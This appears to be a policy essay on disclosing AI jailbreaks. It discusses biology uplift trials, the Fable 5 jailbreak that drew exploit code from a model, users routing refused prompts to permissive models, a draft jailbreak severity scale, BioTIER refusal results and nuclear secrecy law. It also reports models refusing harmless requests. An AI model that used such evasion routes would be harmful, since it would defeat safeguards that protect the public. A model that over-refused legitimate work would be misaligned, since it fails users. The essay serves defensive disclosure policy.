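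Models produced no gain on one task, a long virology problem for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without models scored 0.582, and those with models scored 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where a model could have helped. Some refusals and a missing part of the instructions make this result less reliable. Still, it illustrates how a model can give a lot of uplift to somebody starting from nothing but very little to somebody who already has the right document.

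Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no indication of having trouble with safeguards. If they had none, a published jailbreak would have helped them little, because they were already getting answers. But this is weak evidence, since participants may have had trouble without mentioning it, and Anthropic has since put stricter biology safeguards on its strongest models. Better safeguards make a jailbreak more useful to an attacker, because the model would refuse more of his requests without it.

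Both studies used models from mid-2025, so they are poor guides to how much a model can help a novice now. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests of the company's 2025 models clearly showed that they could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says the evidence no longer supports that assurance for its current models. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believe that AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. The survey measures opinion and doesn't provide a figure for the formula.

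### Plausible text and working weapons

Developers have argued that alarming transcripts prove little. According to Futurism, Alex Sanderford, Anthropic's head of trust, safety policy and enforcement, told The New York Times that "plausible-sounding text" is enormously different from what somebody would need in order to act. OpenAI replied that expert stress-testing of this kind does not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. SFist reports that Google made a similar argument, and that experts still expect a biological attack to require significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

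The companies' argument depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports this argument. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show healthy cells or a steady hand. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Over the eight weeks, participants with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

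Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, consider tacit knowledge a weaker barrier than this suggests, and warn that safety assessments relying on it may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One success shows that the barrier can be overcome, but not how often people fail, and mistakes may matter less in chemistry than in virology.

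Hong and colleagues offer better evidence for Brent and McKelvey's view than that example does. They expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded. Nearly everybody failed the later tasks. Tacit knowledge seems to be a serious obstacle at some steps and a minor one at others, so an attacker's prospects depend on which steps he needs.

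The companies' reply also overstates what the argument for withholding requires, since a jailbreak can be dangerous without giving an attacker everything he needs to act. In the invented example, an attacker with the jailbreak succeeds only 3 times in 10,000, yet publication causes 100 expected deaths. To show that a jailbreak is harmless, a developer has to show that it barely changes the chance of success, not just that the chance remains small.

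Plausible but wrong text could conceivably even set an attacker back. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a convincing wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because it leads a determined user to pursue something that won't work instead of prompting him to look elsewhere. The lower end of Hong and colleagues' interval is consistent with such an effect.

### Who is already looking for help

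The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report offer some evidence about how many people want a model's help with dangerous biology, which trials with recruited novices can't measure.

The platform that passed Claude's refused prompts to more permissive models served dozens of life scientists, many with ties to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic's classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application on enhancing a virus. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the operator returned within days.

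In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about risky influenza work. Classifiers blocked such content on the stronger models, so the researcher used only two weak ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that Claude provided limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

Safeguards did less in the other three cases. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on a dangerous family of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Safeguards also did little to stop two researchers working on toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, because its classifiers are meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

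Anthropic does not describe any of these people as relying on a published jailbreak. They used weaker models, a competitor's models, or requests that looked like ordinary science. A new jailbreak may not help users with so many alternatives very much. The influenza researcher is a possible exception, because the classifiers kept the researcher from using considerably more capable models, and a universal jailbreak of one of those models would have removed that obstacle.

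The report is an incomplete measure of demand because Anthropic can only describe users it caught, and it picked these five as illustrations. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of US biosecurity preparedness under President Obama and read the report before publication, told The New York Times that it was real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors are covertly trying to use advanced AI. Anthropic itself claims less, saying it sees evidence of state-linked research with dangerous applications, by people who routinely evade its controls, but not of an imminent threat made possible by Claude. Neither assessment shows what share of these users intend harm, since a scientist might evade a regional block just to write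 a better grant application.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the baseline became the central issue in a dispute over a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the model's launch, the US government responded to their report by imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

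The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no extra help, and publishing it would have done little harm. Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

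Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

Anthropic argued that the episode had shown that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to intervene. The company began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with trusted organisations for defensive work.

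### A scale for severity

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, which correspond fairly closely to parts of the expected-harm formula.

| Axis | What it measures | Closest part of the formula |
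|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Rise in chance of success |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct tasks the same technique works on | Rise in chance of success, where an attack has several steps |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | New holders who can actually use it |
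| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | New holders of the method |

Adding the scores to get a level has much the same effect as multiplying the inputs in the formula, because each step on the scale is several times worse than the last. A score of zero for capability gain also ends the assessment at CJS-0, just as zero uplift reduces expected harm to zero in the formula. Assessors don't score intent separately. They can raise the resulting level at their discretion, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

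Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today rates CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

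Under the discoverability rule, a technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A tester can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity by publishing it or hold it down by keeping it confidential.

Scoring a jailbreak lower when its reporter keeps it private makes sense because the reporter won't spread it to new people, but others can still find the same technique on their own. An easy jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps private appears to qualify for both the full score and zero. Anthropic proposes to match its response to the severity, so a jailbreak that scores lower because it was kept private could wait longer for a fix. Developers who grade the reports they receive would have some reason to prefer the lower score.

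### What would change for biology

The scale covers only cybersecurity, and several of its rules would need rewriting for biological weapons. A top score for capability gain requires output at the level of a domain expert, or help that significantly speeds experts up. In biology, OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern non-experts. A biological scale would have to give a high score to a jailbreak that lets a beginner do what any competent virologist can do, though the cyber rules might give it only a modest one.

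A moving baseline would also mean something different for biological jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities. Log4Shell became much less dangerous because defenders also learned of it and could scan for it and install a patch. Learning how a pathogen can be misused does not give defenders a comparable patch. If a dozen models come to answer a dangerous biology question, a jailbreak of a thirteenth, equally capable model gives no uplift and would rate zero, even though the world has become more dangerous. That rating would be a fair guide to whether publishing the thirteenth jailbreak does harm, but a very poor guide to how safe the public is.

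Anthropic defines ease of weaponisation in terms of skill with models. The output of a jailbroken coding model may itself be the attack, but a biological attacker still has to acquire materials and do laboratory work, at which most of Hong and colleagues' novices failed. A biological scale would need to score that physical work separately. Assessors would also struggle to verify a model's plan for a weapon, because nobody can safely try it out, whereas Anthropic could check whether other models reproduced the exploit in the Amazon report.

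The closest biological counterpart grades questions and refusals instead of jailbreaks. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at SecureBio, wrote 542 biology prompts and sorted them by risk. The most dangerous 249 cover topics that no general user should get help with. Another 149 concern research with both legitimate and harmful uses, which the researchers would open to verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are deliberately borderline. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the aim as a "Goldilocks" zone, in which a model declines the hazardous prompts and answers the benign ones.

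Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most reliably of the 52 models tested. It declined 96.4% of the prompts that models should not answer for a general user, but it also declined almost a quarter of the harmless ones. At the other extreme, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts it should have refused, or 95.2%. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker with questions like these can usually get a substantive reply from some model without a jailbreak.

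A published jailbreak could still help an attacker, because a jailbroken frontier model might give much better answers than DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model, gives to the same questions. The graders checked only whether a reply contained the requested substance, not whether it was accurate, complete or usable, so BioTIER does not measure that difference in quality.

BioTIER could still supply part of a severity rating. Assessors could measure a jailbreak's breadth by counting how many of BioTIER's high-risk topics it unlocks, then check whether freely available models already answer questions on those topics. They would have to repeat the check often. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A jailbreak of one model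 can therefore become more or less useful when another company adjusts its safeguards.

Marshall and colleagues also describe risk-scoring tools from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. These tools assess the capacity of would-be attackers, risky changes to organisms, and specialised biological AI software. They could help estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed or how much harm a successful attack would cause, but they don't rate techniques for getting past a chatbot's safeguards.

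## How software flaws are disclosed and where jailbreaks differ

A severity rating helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't settle whom the finder should tell or how long the finder should keep quiet afterward. The custom in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt the same practice for jailbreaks. How well it would work for them depends on whether jailbreaks share the features of software flaws that make coordinated disclosure effective.

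### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web browser lets a malicious page read saved passwords. She writes privately to the browser's maker (the "vendor") and describes the flaw in enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. They confirm the flaw, rank it against other reports, and agree with her on an embargo, a period in which neither side tells the public. During the embargo, the engineers write and test a patch. Then both sides publish. The advisory describes the flaw and the remedy, credits the researcher, and includes an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so everyone can refer to the flaw by the same number.

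Users are exposed until they install the patch, so *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) treats the patch's release as a step in the middle of the disclosure process. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, published the guide and has coordinated disclosures since 1988.

A researcher can turn to CERT/CC when a vendor doesn't answer, when the two disagree, or when a flaw affects many companies at once. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that staff try to verify the report, contact the vendor, and plan to publish a Vulnerability Note 45 days after they first attempted contact, or on a negotiated date. Before then, they share the details with trusted people who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. If a vendor disputes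 the finding, they also post the vendor's statement.

Other organisations allow more time. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and recommends treating any figure as the start of a negotiation. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a maximum of 90 days, with earlier publication if the fix comes out sooner.

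### A compromise with a deadline

Coordinated disclosure lies between two extremes, telling everyone everything at once and never telling anyone. Earlier research found neither extreme socially optimal, according to the extracts from the CERT guide in HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Vendors had an interest in silence because a published flaw embarrasses them and helps attackers while customers are still unprotected. Researchers who favoured full publication thought that vendors would otherwise leave flaws unrepaired and users uninformed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe coordinated disclosure as a compromise reached after a long struggle.

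Disclosure practice shifted during the 1990s. Bassill, a security practitioner, recalls in *Vulnerability disclosure* that in the middle of the decade a serious researcher would typically have posted a serious bug to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, but by 2000 would more often have told the vendor first. In October 2000, Hernan (2000) announced to Bugtraq's readers in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that CERT/CC would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would continue to withhold exploits, the programs that demonstrate how to use a flaw.

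Without a deadline, a vendor that receives a private report can postpone the repair with few consequences. Customers don't know about the flaw, so they neither complain nor leave, and engineers have other work that earns money. Once a publication date is fixed, the vendor has to expect that customers, journalists and attackers will all learn of the flaw that day, and that an unpatched product will look far worse than a patched one. A deadline set by a third party also spares the researcher from having to threaten the vendor. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they have no choice but to publish to coerce the vendor.

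CERT/CC brings the publication date forward when there is evidence that attackers are already using a flaw or when the threat is especially serious. It allows more time when the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

### Whether a jailbreak can be fixed

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, write that software patches are often easy to create, usually within weeks, and that they remove the flaw completely. Jailbreaks can rarely be fixed so completely. A model contains no single faulty line to correct, so the developer trains the model, or a classifier in front of it, to recognise the attack, but neither can do so with certainty. Even against a block rate of 99%, roughly what Anthropic claimed for the Amazon jailbreak, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting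 through at least once. Monitoring might catch that person well before the hundredth attempt, but the flaw would remain.

Google goes further and excludes jailbreaks from the programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced the programme's current form that October in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that such a programme isn't the right format for problems with a model's content, which users can report from within the product. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives some reasons for the exclusion. Jailbreaks are hard to tell apart, which makes it difficult to reward whoever reported one first. A model may also have infinitely many of them, and mitigating them fully may be infeasible. According to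 Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has also said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that last claim, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. In *Rapid Response*, for example, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave their defences as little as one successful example of each of six known types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to a thousand variations on each type, and the researchers trained a filter on the results. With one example per type, the best filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions it had not seen more than 15-fold. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average without the machine-written variations and about 1.3% with them. The filter blocked hardly any additional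 ordinary requests.

The experiment is a limited guide to current products. It tested the defence on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all now old, against jailbreaks from 2024. Peng and colleagues prepared the altered versions in advance, so nobody was searching for a way around the new filter. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the defence worked might design an attack to exploit it. They also assume that somebody notices the first successful attack.

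Google and its critics are partly answering different questions. Google's doubts about eliminating jailbreaks look well founded. Peng and colleagues themselves note that attackers publicly broke even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release, and that a decade of work on a similar problem in image recognition brought little progress. But a company that can't prevent the next jailbreak may still be able to block one that has been reported to it. Software vendors patch known flaws even though new ones keep appearing. The difficulty of identifying duplicates complicates paying rewards, but it is a poor reason to have no channel for receiving the method behind a jailbreak.

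Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore have the better case on speed, at least for jailbreaks that resemble ones a filter can learn to recognise. But while a good software patch barely affects honest users, a filter that a developer tightens overnight may also block legitimate work, as Anthropic's did, until somebody has time to refine it.

If one example is enough to train a filter, as the experiment suggests, a private report gives the developer nearly everything it needs to fix the flaw, and the tester doesn't need to publish the technique.

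### One technique and many companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call such flaws transferable and warn that they are riskier to disclose before a fix. Transferable flaws also make the embargo harder to end. If one developer blocks a technique in a day and another takes two months, a tester who publishes on the second day gives attackers a method that still works on the slower company's model.

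Software has this problem too, because many products reuse the same components. CERT/CC notifies all the affected vendors it can identify and negotiates a common disclosure date, but it warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties learn of the flaw and as the embargo lengthens. The centre is now extending this process to AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how reports from a new tool called FLARE-AI can reach CERT/CC, whose staff can then issue CVE identifiers and look for the same weakness in other vendors' products.

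When a jailbreak affects only the few companies with the most capable models, the list of people to notify is short. For other flaws, it can be impossible to list everyone who should be notified. CERT/CC once published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step. The inventors of gradient descent could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. A weakness in a popular open-weight model raises the same problem because anyone may have built a service on a copy.

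### What a fix leaves behind

Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media, because people could collect dangerous information before the developer fixes the flaw. Those people would still have the information after the fix. A software patch doesn't retrieve stolen data either, but victims of a browser flaw can change their passwords, while no similar step makes a leaked laboratory protocol useless.

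Peng and colleagues caution that rapid repair may be inadequate where a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. It works better where misuse requires prolonged use of the model, since the repair then interrupts the project. Biological weapons seem to involve both kinds of misuse. An attacker could save a set of protocols in an afternoon, but weeks later he might need help working out why his cells had died. A rapid repair would deny him that later help, which for a novice may be worth more than the protocols.

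A jailbreak is therefore more dangerous than many software flaws if left unfixed for the same number of days. An embargo should last until the fix works, even if a customary deadline passes first, and the developer should aim to finish in days. CERT/CC chose a 45-day deadline because that is already hard to meet for a large organisation that must repair and test complicated software. A company that can retrain a filter quickly needs less time.

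### Who can protect themselves

A major argument for publishing a software flaw is that users can act on the information by installing the patch, switching off the vulnerable feature or changing products. In 2004, CERT/CC caused controversy by advising people to use a different browser. Even without a patch, such advice lets users reduce their own risk.

The user is the potential victim of a browser flaw but the potential attacker in a weapons jailbreak, whose victims may never have used a chatbot. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks is that they typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. That reasoning is sensible for a jailbreak that produces an insult, but it misses most of the harm from a weapon, which falls on people outside the session. Those people can't protect themselves by installing a patch, and a customer who reads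 about the jailbreak and switches to a safer chatbot doesn't stop an attacker from using the unsafe one.

Businesses that build products on somebody else's model are a partial exception, because they can add their own filter or change suppliers. To do so, they need to know which model is weak, but they seldom need the jailbreak prompt. CERT/CC recognises that in software, too, announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until one exists.

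Two of the usual timing rules therefore work badly for jailbreaks. CERT/CC publishes sooner when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because users urgently need to defend themselves. If attackers were already using a biological jailbreak, telling the developer and the government would become more urgent, but publishing the technique would enable more attackers without helping anyone defend against them. Publication deadlines are also less effective, because they put pressure on a vendor only if the vendor believes the finder will publish. A developer may reasonably doubt that a responsible tester would ever post an unfixed jailbreak for weapons questions.

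A tester can restore some of the pressure by setting a deadline for publishing part of the finding. At the deadline, the tester names the model and reports that its safeguards failed but withholds the technique, much as CERT/CC announced flaws in 2000 without the exploits. Mindgard followed this pattern with the Kimi jailbreak, whether or not by design. It published 47 days after notifying Moonshot, close to CERT/CC's interval. Moonshot could believe a threat to publish because publication endangered the company's reputation far more than it endangered the public.

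### When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe give a general account of when publication helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote it after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but released in stages, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Researchers who published similar models also drew on computer security, but to argue for openness, saying that malicious actors could easily build their own models and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that such arguments suit software flaws because of particular facts about software, and that nobody could assume the same was true of AI.

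In their account, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will start working on it, whether an effective solution exists, and how cheaply that solution can be distributed. These factors favour publishing software flaws because somebody else will probably find them, a complete patch is usually possible, and the patch can be distributed over the internet almost for free.

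Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research in general would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which engineers cannot patch. The conclusion covers only misuse, not the other benefits of open science.

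One of their recommendations conflicts with the way the previous section measured uplift. They think a researcher should disregard the arguments that another group will soon publish the same thing and that a publication adds little to what is already in print. She should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. The previous section's baseline is still the right way to measure what one more jailbreak adds, but their rule guards against a real mistake when testers decide whether to publish. Gleave's research found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two frontier models. If everyone who found one published it because it added little to the rest, attackers would have so many to choose from that developers would struggle to block them all.

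Their account favours telling the developer about a flaw in a filter that it runs on its own servers and can fix in a day. An effective fix exists, and distributing it takes almost no effort because the developer changes the filter once for every user. These facts don't favour telling the public first, since only the developer can make the repair and attackers could use the technique until it does. Publishing after the fix carries much less risk, provided that other companies have checked their own models and the old filter isn't still protecting an earlier version. It also lets outside researchers learn from the mistake and lets customers see how quickly the company responded. Coordinated disclosure suits this case well, with an embargo much shorter than 45 days if no other company has the flaw.

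For a weakness in an open-weight model, an embargo gives the developer time to train a more resistant version and companies that host the model time to put a filter in front of it. But after the embargo ends, the technique still works on every copy that people have already downloaded. Skilled attackers are also more likely to find the weakness themselves, because they can experiment on their own computers, where no one monitors failed attempts. Publishing the technique would therefore mainly help less skilled attackers, against whom secrecy matters most.

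The account therefore supports keeping the technique private indefinitely while telling hosts, business customers and governments that the model is vulnerable. The exception is a model such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which answers most forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so hiding one protects little.

The closest parallel that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss comes from locks. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and replace locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Building owners at least have a reason to change their locks, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has every reason to keep the vulnerable version.

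## Secrecy in nuclear weapons law and in biology publishing

In computer security, the person who finds a flaw and the vendor agree on when to publish it. For nuclear weapons, US law can override their decision, because it treats some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Biology has no comparable law. Most biological knowledge is unclassified, and authors, editors and funders judge case by case whether to withhold something. A tester who uses one jailbreak to ask a chatbot about both subjects therefore has to follow two sets of rules.

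The difference has a lot to do with how the fields developed. American nuclear weapons came from the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme that employed many leading academic scientists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, that experience made peacetime control of scientific information seem less strange to them than it would have before the war. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know a bomb's design. Microbiology developed in universities and hospitals around the world, and vaccine developers need much of the knowledge that could help someone misuse a pathogen. A secrecy law broad enough to cover that knowledge would also obstruct medicine.

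### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of information called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition doesn't mention devices that only scatter radioactive material, so it probably doesn't cover much of what a chatbot might reveal about radiological weapons.

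Most government secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from its creation, whoever creates it. Zhang and Henderson note in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this would include something a Princeton undergraduate worked out alone. According to the encyclopedia article *Born secret*, scholars consider the doctrine unique in US law because it can criminalize discussing information that is already public. The Energy Department has called the doctrine controversial.

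The criminal provision, which Counsel Stack's *Communication of Restricted Data* reproduces, applies to anyone who has Restricted Data "lawfully or unlawfully". Communicating it is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or has reason to believe that somebody will use the data to do either. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break the law, so the government can act before publication.

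This seems less automatic under the Energy Department's regulations. The department may classify information that private people generated without a government contract, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that decision, and they must make it in writing. They can't delegate it, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The department must then announce the decision publicly, though the announcement need not reveal any details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*.

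It isn't clear how these rules fit together. If information is secret from the start, as the doctrine's name suggests, and the written decision only confirms that status, a tester's transcript could be Restricted Data before any official has seen it. If the written decision is what makes private information secret, the tester is probably safe until the Secretary acts. Anyone deciding whether to share a nuclear answer would be wise to assume the first, stricter reading.

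### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, the government used these powers against the magazine *The Progressive* over an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. His sources were open to the public, but by combining what they told him, he revealed an idea not widely known at the time.

In *United States v. Progressive*, the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to forbid publication. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger was in revealing "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court can hear the full case.

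The court never held that full hearing. In September 1979, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the injunction had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

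The government's argument supports one of the main reasons for withholding a chatbot's answers. Facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous once somebody selects and connects them, which is much of what a chatbot does for a novice. But the case also shows that this kind of secrecy is fragile. The injunction lasted less than six months because other people besides Morland could connect the facts, and the lawsuit had made it public that there was something to find. A jailbreak that many testers could discover independently is also likely to stay secret only briefly, even if the first person to find it withholds it.

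The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because Judge Warren could stop one publisher from printing one manuscript, while a chatbot writes a new answer for every user. A court would have to issue its order against the developer or the release of the model.

### Whether a chatbot's answer could fall under the Act

Zhang and Henderson, who research AI and law at Princeton, think that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb might well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model learned only from public sources. They see a high chance of liability. They also think the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

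They distinguish between models that a developer hosts and models that anyone can download. If a hosted model has filters that can stop it from revealing nuclear secrets, perhaps only its outputs could be born secret. If people can extract the information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves, or at least those that encode it, might be Restricted Data.

Zhang and Henderson doubt that developers could protect themselves by arguing that they don't want anyone to build a bomb. Once Judge Warren found the information potentially injurious, he seems to have assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" its article would injure the country. A court that followed him might use a developer's own safety warnings as evidence, such as Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that its models were substantially closer to posing real CBRN risks than they had been a year before. Perversely,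 a company that studied the risk and told the public about it would then be in a worse legal position than one that never looked.

All this relies heavily on a single preliminary order by a trial court, which doesn't bind other courts, as Zhang and Henderson acknowledge. "High chance" therefore seems too strong. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether the government could classify AI research. They find an administrative precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, but conclude that such classification would be a classic prior restraint, a government order that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are very reluctant to allow those. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects text produced with a language model as a tool, but likely not model weights. If they are right, the government would have more trouble suppressing a transcript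 than controlling the model that produced it.

Zhang and Henderson write about developers, but the Act's wording could also apply to testers. The Act lists writings and notes among the things that can contain Restricted Data, and a saved transcript is a writing. A tester who sent the transcript to the developer or the Energy Department to help repair the model would hardly have reason to believe that the recipient would use it to injure the United States. Posting the transcript online comes much closer to the offence. Leaving out the prompts would make little difference, because the Act applies to the nuclear information regardless of how the tester got it.

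Testers without a security clearance also can't tell whether an answer contains anything secret, because they don't know what the secrets are. Showing the answer to several physicists for a second opinion could spread it. The regulations in the eCFR also provide for classification by association or compilation, so a large set of nuclear test questions might be sensitive even if each question is harmless. A tester can ask outside experts whether a biological answer is realistic, as The New York Times did with seven virologists, but the sensible course with a nuclear answer is to stop and contact the government.

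It is less clear whether any of this secrecy prevents nuclear attacks. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a below-average physics student by his own account, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work. Phillips had wanted to show that the country needed stronger controls on plutonium. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without such material, however good the instructions. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct the secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps, such as obtaining the material. This argument applies poorly to biology, where the starting materials are much easier to get.

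### A classifier built with the government

Because developers can't see the nuclear secrets their models must not reveal, Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

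The NNSA couldn't reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA examples and ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

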